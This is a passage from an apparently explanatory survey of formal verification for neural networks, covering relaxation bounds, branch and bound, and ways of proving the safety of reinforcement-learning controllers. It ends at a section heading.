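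Salman and colleagues tested whether the limit is usually close to the truth, in which case it would matter little. They solved a separate linear program for every hidden neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. They measured the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or could get wrong after a small change to the pixels. The figures below are for two networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. One was trained on images altered by an attack, and the other was trained using Wong and Kolter's bound.

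| Method | Trained on attacks | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by an attack | at least 15.9% | at least 13.4% |
| Exact solver, up to an hour per problem | between 16.3% and 34.4% | 14.5% |
| Best linear relaxation | at most 61.6% | at most 17.2% |
| Wong and Kolter's single pass | at most 71.3% | at most 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacks, the huge computation lowered the bound by only about ten percentage points, leaving it far above what the exact solver could establish. The relaxation was much tighter for the network trained on the bound. How much the barrier matters therefore depends heavily on how a network was trained.

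The small example also shows the cause. At x = 0, the relaxation allows p to be 0.5 while q is 0, although the two nodes compute the same function. A relaxation over several neurons together could include the constraint p = q, which would give the exact answer. Such multi-neuron relaxations exist, but they take more computation.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) got past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, which gives a tighter relaxation than the triangle when a neuron has several inputs. Its fast algorithm gave better results than the strongest method the barrier allows. The method would not improve the small example, where each neuron has only one input.

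Another way past the barrier is semidefinite programming, which Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues applied to multilayer ReLU networks in 2018. It uses the fact that a = max(0, z) is true exactly when a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. A linear program can't include the last condition because it multiplies variables together. The semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two values with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products would be. Because the products link neurons to each other, the bounds can be tighter than those from triangles, though Salman and colleagues note that in some cases they are looser. The number of variables grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the method needs a lot of computation. One version, SDP-FO, took two to three hours on a GPU to check a single property.

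### Branch and bound on graphics processors

The barrier limits the bound that a single relaxation can give for the whole set X, but a verifier can get a tighter bound by dividing the problem first. After a split, some unstable ReLUs become stable, and their triangles shrink to exact lines. If the verifier splits every unstable ReLU, nothing remains to relax and the bound is exact.

Branch and bound uses this. The verifier calculates an upper bound on the violation and runs the network on promising inputs. If the bound is below zero, the property holds, and any input with a violation above zero is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem and treats each part the same way, discarding a part once its bound falls below zero. In the worst case the number of parts still grows exponentially, as it does for Reluplex, but a good bound can eliminate a part long before the verifier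 has split all of its ReLUs.

The verifier can split either the range of an input, which suits networks with few inputs such as ACAS Xu, or the sign of a hidden neuron. According to De Palma and colleagues, neuron splits are better for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons. To choose a neuron, one common rule quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. A more careful rule takes the best few candidates, calculates the actual bounds after each split, and chooses the best. De Palma and colleagues combined this second rule with their dual bounds in a verifier called BaDNB, which reduced average verification times by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers.

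Bound propagation is fast enough to examine a great many parts, but in its original form it does not make full use of neuron splits. Suppose the verifier has to prove the mirror-image property of the small network, y ≥ −0.25, and splits on the first neuron. In the active case, x ≥ 0 and p = x. The verifier calculated the range of q before the split, so it still uses the upper line q ≤ (x + 1)/2. This gives:

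y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2

Plain bound propagation minimises the right-hand side over all of [−1, 1] and gets −1, at x = −1, even though this case excludes negative inputs.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this by giving each split its own multiplier, β. In the example, the verifier subtracts βx from the right-hand side. Since x cannot be negative in this case, this cannot raise the value, so the bound stays valid for any β ≥ 0. With β = 0.5, the expression becomes −0.5 for every x, and the bound rises from −1 to −0.5.

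Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β, and with the ranges of the hidden neurons fixed, this method gives the same bound as a linear program that includes the splits. The multipliers also let the verifier detect contradictory splits, such as a combination of active and inactive neurons that no input can produce. The bound for such a case can improve without limit, so the verifier discards the case. Branch and bound with β is therefore sound and complete. With CROWN alone, it is complete only if a linear solver checks for contradictions, because CROWN can't detect them.

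Bound propagation is faster because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can carry out for many parts of the problem at once, whereas linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel. On one set of 100 image-classification properties, an older verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 parts per property on average and took 2,368 seconds, while Beta-CROWN examined about 208,000 parts in 118 seconds. The older verifier ran out of time on 36% of the properties and Beta-CROWN on 3%. The older verifier's figures come from its own developers, who used different hardware, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

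Wang and colleagues also compared kinds of relaxation on networks trained on adversarial images. The table gives the share of 200 test images for which each method proved that small pixel changes cannot alter a correct answer, and the average time per image. PRIMA is a multi-neuron relaxation. The last row gives the share of images for which an attack failed to change a correct answer, which no sound verifier can exceed.

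| Method | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% (0.1 seconds) | 21.5% (0.5 seconds) |
| SDP-FO | 43.4% (over 20 hours) | 32.8% (over 25 hours) |
| PRIMA | 44.5% (136 seconds) | 38.0% (344 seconds) |
| Beta-CROWN with branching | 70.5% (21 seconds) | 46.5% (32 seconds) |
| Survived the attack | 76.5% | 65.0% |

Beta-CROWN uses the same relaxation as CROWN, the loosest of those compared here. It did better because it could split each problem thousands of times. For nearly a fifth of the photographs, however, neither the attack nor any of the verifiers settled the question. The tool built on this method, α,β-CROWN, won the verification competition in 2021.

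### Shrinking the problem after each split

In the last example, Beta-CROWN's bound of −0.5 was still too low to prove y ≥ −0.25. The remaining error comes from q, whose triangle covers the range [−1, 1] even though x can no longer be negative. The verifier could split on q too, or recalculate the ranges of all hidden neurons. In large networks, recalculating the ranges after every split takes too long, so tools usually calculate them once at the start and keep them.

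*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates them with less computation. Bound propagation has already produced linear bounds for every neuron in terms of the input, so a split on a neuron implies a linear inequality that the input must satisfy. The verifier can use this inequality to cut away part of the input box. In the example, the inequality is x ≥ 0, which shrinks the box to [0, 1]. This makes q stable, and y = x − x = 0 follows immediately.

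With more inputs, the inequality usually cuts off a corner of the box at an angle, and Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to deal with it. Relaxed clipping finds the smallest box that contains what is left. Complete clipping uses the exact remaining region to tighten the range of each chosen neuron. Take two inputs, both in [−1, 1], with the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ can be at most 0, and the same is true the other way round. The new box is [−1, 0] for both inputs. Now consider a neuron that computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5:

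| Region | Largest value of the neuron |
|---|---|
| Original box | 3.5 |
| After relaxed clipping | 0.5 |
| After complete clipping | −0.5 |

Only complete clipping proves that this neuron is inactive. It also uses a dual problem, but with one multiplier per inequality, however many inputs there are. The bound is a piecewise linear function of that multiplier, so the verifier only has to sort the points where the slope changes and pick the best one. With several inequalities, it adjusts their multipliers one after another. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations, and the bounds were about equally accurate.

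Bounds on the output can also clip the box by removing inputs for which the property is already proved. For the original property, y ≤ 0.25, CROWN's line with α = 1 is y ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x, which is at most 0.25 when x ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can ignore those inputs. The line with α = 0 does the same for x ≤ −0.5. On the remaining interval, [−0.5, 0.5], the triangles are half as large and give a bound of 0.25, which proves the property without a split.

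Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, which also won the 2025 competition. On the ACAS Xu networks, complete clipping reduced the number of parts from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. Relaxed clipping left more parts but took only about 150 seconds. On another benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of parts but nearly doubled the running time, because the extra work on each part took more time than it saved.

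Clipping helped most with properties about the stability of neural controllers, which involve few inputs but wide input ranges. On one such benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of parts by 96%, from 142 million to 5 million. For a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN failed to finish in three days without clipping, but took about 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the quadrotor had to be stable over a larger region, only complete clipping finished within three days, taking 29 hours and roughly 1.5 billion parts.

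## What can be proved about a reinforcement-learning policy?

The verifiers described so far check properties of a single pass through a network. This is enough to check individual decisions, such as whether a policy ever takes a forbidden action in some region of observations. Proving a claim about a whole run, such as that a robot never crashes, also requires a model of the environment and is usually much harder.

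### Single decisions

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, ran checks like those on the Turtlebot for policies that manage computer systems. These policies suit verification because their networks are small and each input has a clear meaning, such as how long recent data packets took to arrive. One of them, DeepRM, has only 20 neurons and decides when to start jobs that are waiting for processor time and memory. The team described four situations in which the right decision is obvious, and checked each one with Marabou in a few seconds. Three of the four properties failed. For example, the policy could try to start a job when other jobs were already using all of the processor and memory. (The paper is inconsistent about which property held.)

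The team had to modify the systems before verifying them, and some of the originals include hand-written rules that override the network. The failures therefore might not occur in the original systems.

### Listing every unsafe input

A developer can't tell from a single counterexample whether there are a handful of others or a large region of them. Some tools therefore search for all the inputs in X on which the policy acts unsafely. For a ReLU network, these inputs form flat-sided regions whose volumes a program can add up. Branch and bound works here too. The tool keeps the parts of X in which every input is unsafe, discards those in which every input is safe, and splits the rest.

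The exact version of this problem is #P-hard. Problems in this class ask how many solutions exist, and computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems, which only ask whether a solution exists. In a comparison that Marzari and colleagues published in their July 2026 survey, an exact tool took 6,352 seconds, or nearly two hours, on a small collision-avoidance policy called VCAS. Three approximate tools each found about 90% of the unsafe region in under 13 seconds. The table gives the share each approximate tool found and the time it took.

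| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other aircraft (VCAS) | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Landing a simulated spacecraft | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP had no approximation error in these tests. The other two tools are mostly faster because they rely on sampling, which led to errors of up to 0.5%.

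Developers can use a list of unsafe regions to decide where to collect more training data or hand control to a backup system. But the size of an unsafe region is a poor measure of risk, because the policy's earlier actions determine whether it gets there.

### Why safe steps do not add up to a safe run

Suppose a verifier proves that a car's policy always obeys a rule to brake when an obstacle is within 30 metres. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking 30 metres from the obstacle, it obeys the rule at every step but still hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. The proof is correct, but finding out that the rule is inadequate at this speed requires a model of the brakes.

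*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) uses a model to work out which individual decisions matter. In its simplified game, two aircraft fly towards each other at the same constant horizontal speed and can accelerate only up or down. One aircraft, the intruder, tries to cause a collision. The other, controlled by a policy with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, tries to avoid a collision and can accelerate slightly harder than the intruder.

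In this study, a state is critical if some actions leave the aircraft able to escape on the next step and others do not. States where every action leaves an escape need no check. If in every critical state the policy chooses an action that leaves an escape, a run that begins with an escape available never ends in a collision. A verifier can therefore prove that whole runs are safe by checking the policy's decision in each of many critical states.

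The team divided the possible combinations of relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time until conflict into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 (less than 1%) were critical. The solver Z3 proved the policy safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes and found counterexamples in more than 90% of the others. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because the team replaced the curved limits on safe acceleration with cautious stepped ones, but the policy was still far from passing verification. Ordinary testing might have missed this, since only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube.

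Eliyahu and colleagues took a different approach and put several decisions into one query. Their tool, whiRL, makes k copies of the policy network, one for each step, and asks Marabou for a sequence of states x₁, …, xₖ that satisfies:

I(x₁) and T(x₁, x₂) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) and (B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ))

Bounded model checking searches for a run of limited length from a starting state to a bad state. It uses the formulas I, which is true of possible starting states, T, which is true of a pair of states if the second can follow the first, and B, which is true of bad states. T contains the model of the environment. Where the environment could not be described exactly, T was made to allow every real step and some impossible ones. A proof therefore still holds for the real system, but a counterexample may include an impossible step.

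Some requirements are about what happens eventually, so no single state can violate them. For these, whiRL searches for a loop, a sequence of states that returns to an earlier state without passing through a good one.

whiRL ran both kinds of query on Aurora, a policy with 48 neurons that decides how fast a computer should send data over the Internet. Aurora should slow down when many packets are getting lost, but whiRL found a single-step counterexample in which it does not. The tool found no loop of up to eight steps in which Aurora keeps failing to slow down, so the bad decision may do little harm. Aurora should also eventually speed up when conditions are excellent, but whiRL found a case in which it keeps lowering its rate to the minimum and then stays there.

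Verification time grows quickly with the number of steps. If one copy of a network has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, k copies have up to 2ᵏⁿ. The loop search for heavy packet loss took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. With nine steps, it had not finished after 24 hours.

whiRL also found that Pensieve, a policy that chooses the resolution of streamed video, could show nearly all of a short video at the lowest resolution even though the connection was fast. On a slow connection, it never kept choosing higher resolutions in any of the runs that the tool could cover. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward function explains the difference, because it heavily penalises pauses in the video. When they checked Pensieve and Aurora during training, the properties that eventually held were already true at an early stage. For Aurora, they held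 after the first of seven training episodes, while the others never held at all.

### Following every run at once

Reachability analysis tracks a whole set of states. It starts with every state in which the system might begin and computes a set that contains every state it could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, every run is safe up to the last step computed. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the closed loop as:

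xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) = g(xₜ)

Here π is the policy, f is the model of the environment, and g combines the two. Computing the exact set of next states is generally intractable, so tools compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. Any extra states in this larger set carry over to the next step.

Interval arithmetic can quickly produce bounds that are too loose, as a cart on a track shows. At each step the policy moves the cart halfway back to the centre, so from position x the action is u = −0.5x and the next position is x + u = 0.5x. If x is in [−1, 1], the next position is in [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1.5] because it treats x and u as independent and adds their ranges, [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5].

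| Step | True range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The cart settles at the centre, but the calculated range grows by half at every step. Bound propagation would give the exact answer here because it keeps the connection between u and x. With nonlinear dynamics and larger networks, some error remains at every step. Tools limit this error by describing the sets with polynomials instead of boxes, or by splitting the starting set and analysing each part.

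The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests such tools on neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmarks. The table gives selected results for the three tools that attempted the most benchmarks.

| System (state variables) | Property | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | keeps a safe distance for 5 s when the car ahead slows | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
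| Double pendulum (4) | stays within set limits for 1 s | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Airplane (12) | stays within set limits for 2 s | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor (12) | reaches and holds an altitude within 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Wheeled robot, standard training (4) | avoids an obstacle and reaches a goal in 6 s | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
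| Wheeled robot, robust training (4) | same | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | obeys a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

These are small problems. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and the proofs cover only seconds of operation. Many proofs also depend on splitting the set of starting states into smaller parts. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the starting positions and speeds into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only when the range of each starting position and speed was narrowed to a hundredth of its original width.

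In the docking benchmark, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set exploded. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's distance. Another difficult benchmark was a pole on a cart whose controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in a ten-second run. CORA proved that the controller balances the pole, but only after the team cut each starting range to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original volume.

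CORA took about 180 times longer on the wheeled robot's network with standard training than on the robust version, which is the same size but was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The tools have made little progress on the hard cases since 2025. JuliaReach became faster, but the list of proved, refuted and unsolved instances hardly changed.

### Requirements about order and repetition

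Reachability analysis works well for requirements like "never enter this region" and "be in that region by a certain time". Other requirements are about the order of events or things that must keep happening. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot in an office building. It must keep returning to both offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once:

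□◇office₁ and □◇office₂ and □(busy → not conference) and ◇break

The combination □◇ means "always eventually", so however long the robot has been running, it must visit that office again.

A model checker first turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks what the robot has done. For the two offices, the automaton has three states. It moves from the first state to the second when the robot visits one office, to the third when the robot visits the other, and then back to the first to begin a new round.

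The checker then combines the automaton with the policy and its environment. Each state of this product pairs a state of the building with a state of the automaton, and the policy's action determines which pair comes next. The robot breaks the rule about the offices if it can enter a loop that never completes a round. If the building has finitely many states, the checker can search for such a loop, so its answer holds for runs of any length.

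The product can be exponentially larger than the original system. Marzari and colleagues consider the method intractable for policies with many inputs or long horizons. If positions and speeds vary continuously, the developer must also group them into a finite number of states, which causes the same kind of overestimation as in reachability analysis.

When the environment is random, the checker can compute the probability that a property holds. Suppose that at each attempt to cross an icy corridor a robot succeeds with probability 0.8, falls with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability p of eventually getting across satisfies:

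p = 0.8 + 0.15p

This gives p ≈ 0.94, so the robot meets a requirement of at least 90% but not one of 95%. For larger systems, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool called COOL-MC. It looks up the policy's action in each state the policy can reach and adds to the model only the states that action could lead to. Another program, Storm, then computes the probability for the whole system instead of estimating it from sample runs.

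### Certificate functions

A certificate function allows a verifier to prove something about unlimited time by checking one step. The most common kind is a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state x* and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces it by at least a fixed proportion, the system must approach the target. For a system that moves in steps, the conditions are:

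V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1

For the cart, V(x) = |x| works. Each step halves the distance to the centre, so the second condition holds with κ = 0.5. This proves that the cart approaches the centre from any starting point. Interval arithmetic could not show that the cart stays on the track.

For most systems the conditions hold only near the target, and a run might leave the area where they hold. Li and colleagues deal with this by choosing a box B and a level ρ. The verifier then has to prove that for every x in B:

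V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B

If a run starts in B with V below ρ, its next state is also in B and has a lower V, so the same argument applies to every later step. All such starting states belong to the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system converges to its target. The size of the certified region matters as much as the proof, because a valid certificate may cover only a tiny area around the target.

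For a system that moves continuously, the decrease condition uses the gradient of V:

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x)

The left-hand side is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. To bound it, α,β-CROWN adds the gradient calculation to the network as extra nodes. Both sides of the inequality approach zero near the target, which makes it very hard to check there, so tools leave out a small area around the target. The proof then shows that runs enter this area and stay there. The verifier also has to show that the system cannot leave B.

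A barrier function h proves that a system stays safe, without showing that it gets anywhere. The developer chooses h so that it is negative in every dangerous state, and the verifier proves that wherever h(x) ≥ 0:

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), for some α > 0

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and the condition prevents it from decreasing further, so a run that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

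Finding a Lyapunov function V or a barrier function h by hand is difficult, so researchers often train a network to represent it. For example, a learner fits V to sample states, a verifier looks for states that violate the conditions, and the learner trains on those states until none remain. A learned certificate is much less risky than a learned specification, because if V is wrong, the verifier finds a violation and there is no proof. The requirement that the system converge to x* doesn't depend on V. With a barrier function, someone must still check that h is negative in every state that is actually dangerous.

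Certificate proofs have become faster and cover larger regions, mostly for systems with few state variables. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) presents a method that trains the controller and the Lyapunov function V together and concentrates on states near the estimated edge of the region of attraction. The certified regions were between 5 and 150,000 times larger in volume than those from earlier methods. Verification was up to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, an older general-purpose solver.

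The region where a controller is proved to work can be smaller than the region where it actually works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller with three state variables that uses a magnet to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions, but the Lyapunov function V also decreased in states outside the certified region, which suggests that the controller works from more starting points than the proof covers.

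In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use a ReLU network as V. It divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear in each one. Its lowest value in a region is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. Its gradient is constant within each region, so only the dynamics and the policy can introduce nonlinearity when the verifier checks that V decreases. The team proved that the problem is co-NP-complete, so the work still grows exponentially in the worst case.

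On an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, this method took 11 seconds, while three rival methods took between 5 and 12 minutes. It also handled a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a controller with four layers of 64 neurons. It took 53 minutes to prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold across a box in which each joint is up to 22.5 degrees from its target. Two rivals ran out of time after an hour, and the third failed with an error. A run that starts near the edge of the box could leave it, so by the argument above the guarantee of convergence covers only a level set of V that fits inside the box. Without a neural controller, the method handled up to ten state variables, in a model of an epidemic spreading through a network, which took 77 seconds.

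### Statistical guarantees, memory and teams

If an exact proof is out of reach, a developer can settle for a statistical guarantee. About 38,000 runs from independently chosen starting conditions are enough to estimate the policy's probability of failure to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network. But the guarantee is weak for rare events, because a failure that occurs once in a million runs would probably not appear in the sample.

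Statistical methods are particularly useful for recurrent policies. A recurrent policy chooses its action based on the latest observation and a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed. A verifier that lets each of these numbers vary freely within a range will include combinations that no history could produce, so it may report violations that cannot occur.

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) presents RNN-ProVe, a tool that estimates what share of a policy's reachable hidden states lead to a bad action, with an error margin and a confidence level. It samples from states that a trained classifier recognises as reachable, so the result depends on that classifier. Part of the specification is learned, in the sense that the classifier determines which cases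 the check covers.

For a team of cooperating agents, RNN-ProVe checks each policy separately and reports the result for the worst one. This keeps the calculation manageable, but separate checks may miss failures that arise from the agents' combined actions. Two robots might each follow the rule "enter the doorway if it is empty" and still collide in it. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks guarantee that the whole team is safe.

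### When the model of the environment is wrong

Every closed-loop proof above is about a model of the environment. Most methods assume that the developer knows the dynamics or has an accurate approximation of them. If the real system behaves in a way the model does not allow, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer guarantees anything about the real system.

Suppose the cart's motor is stronger than the model assumes, so that the next position is x + cu instead of x + u. With u = −0.5x, this equals (1 − 0.5c)x. The cart still approaches the centre if c is between 0 and 4. If c is 5, each step multiplies its position by −1.5, so it swings further from the centre each time. The proof that the policy works assumes c = 1, so it doesn't rule out this failure.

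In the 2026 ARCH-COMP results, some verdicts depended on how the system was modelled. One benchmark involves an aircraft whose pilot follows the advisories of a neural collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. When the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it avoids the other aircraft if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. They refuted the same claim for a pilot who always chooses the worst one. In another benchmark, three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into position in time when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found that the pendulum arrives too late.

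One remedy is to allow for errors in the model. Li and colleagues add a disturbance w to the dynamics, which can take any value up to some limit at each step. The decrease condition becomes:

V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

The function ψ(w) measures how much a disturbance w can raise V. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, and ν/κ is at most ρ, then V never rises above ρ in a run that starts in B with V at most ρ. Suppose an unknown push moves the cart by up to 0.1 at each step. Then ν = 0.1 and, since κ = 0.5 for the cart, ν/κ = 0.2. A cart that starts within 0.2 of the centre stays within that distance, although it may never settle exactly at the centre.

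*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) applies this idea to neural controllers, using α,β-CROWN to search for the highest level ρ at which the proof succeeds. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function for a whole range of model parameters. For the cart, V(x) = |x| would work for every c between 0.5 and 3, because each step reduces the distance to the centre by at least a quarter. The developer still has to choose the range, and a motor with c = 5 would be outside this one. A wider range is safer but makes the proof harder, and if it is too wide, there may be no controller that satisfies the conditions.

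Sometimes the model of the environment is a trained network. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark for verifying the stability of a quadrotor controller, where a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. This avoids sines and cosines, which many verifiers cannot handle. A proof on this benchmark shows that the controller stabilises the network's approximation of a quadrotor. To extend the proof to the original equations, someone would have to bound the network's error throughout the certified region and include that bound as a disturbance.

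## Can a simpler model or an account of the network's internals shorten the proof?

The verifiers described so far work through a network's weights without using information about what the network has learned. If a policy is too complex to verify this way, developers can verify a simpler model that does the same job, then use it to replace or guard the network. Researchers can also work out how the network produces its answers and use this to skip most of the cases in a proof.

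### Verifying a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used decision trees as the simpler model. A decision tree maps an observation to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single input, such as whether a ball's horizontal position is below 12. All the observations that follow the same path through the tree form a box and lead to the same action. A tree with 31 nodes has only 16 such boxes, and a verifier has no ReLUs to split.

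Good trees are hard to train by trial and error. The team's algorithm, VIPER, therefore starts with a trained network and teaches a tree to imitate it. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the latest tree (in the first round, the network) and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from the data that favours states where a mistake is costly.
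4. Train a new tree on the sample.

VIPER runs the tree itself because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached, and the tree has to learn what to do there. At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is:

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a and then follows the network, V(s) is the total if it follows the network from the start, and the minimum is over all actions. If the ball in a game of Pong is far away and the three possible actions lead to future rewards of 20, 20 and 19, the weight is 1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the rewards are 20, 5 and 0, the weight is 20, so this state is 20 times as likely as the first to enter the sample. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an earlier method without these weights needed 7,967.

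Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong works internally, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, they measured how far an observation can change before the tree's action might change, which took under three seconds per state. For a neural network playing the same game, Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and timed out after an hour on a fifth state.

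The researchers were able to attempt a closed-loop proof for a simpler game, in which a wall replaces the opponent. Their controller, a decision tree with 31 nodes, played perfectly in 50 test games. To prove that it never loses, it is enough to show that every ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies to the next 40. The solver Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. Adding a node to the tree fixed this, as did making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

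This proof covers the tree and not the network it imitates, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree. The original network did not have the flaw that Z3 found, but Bastani and colleagues noted that they could not tell whether it had others.

Harder tasks also need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes that earned slightly less reward than the network, and the team reported no proof about it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people also cannot follow the logic of a tree that deep.

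### A verified program that guards the network

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, left the network in control and used a simple program as a backup. For an inverted pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program is a single line:

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω

Their tool finds the numbers by running candidate programs in simulation. It adjusts them to match the network's actions, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. It then searches for a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

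- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′

E is a barrier function like h in the previous section, with the sign reversed, so it proves that the program never reaches an unsafe state. If the tool cannot find a suitable E for all the starting states, it looks for a program that is safe when started from some of them, then adds programs for the rest. One version of the pendulum needed three programs.

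In operation, a guard (Zhu and colleagues call it a shield) predicts the state the network's action would lead to. If E is at or below zero there, the guard allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the program's action, which keeps the system inside the region the proof covers.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, each for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. The table shows five of these systems. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settled.

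| System | Failures without the guard | Interventions by the guard | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Line of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The guard prevented every failure, and the guarded network settled faster than the program did alone. Even for the oscillator, the guard overrode fewer than 2% of decisions. About a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary because the network's action would have been safe.

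The proof covers the network and guard together. Zhu and colleagues warn that a proof about the program does not necessarily hold for the network, which may do things the program never does. In seven of the 15 systems, the network never failed and the guard never intervened during testing, but this does not prove that the network alone would never fail.

The guard also depends on a model of the environment, both for the proof and for predicting the next state. If the environment changes in a known way, a new guard is fairly quick to build. When the team made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, the unguarded network failed 77 times. Building a new guard took less than ten minutes, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25.

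These methods suit systems with a few meaningful state variables (18 at most in these tests) and a simple safe strategy. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the one-line pendulum program, so a proof of its behavior would have to be about the network itself.

### Proofs based on how a network works

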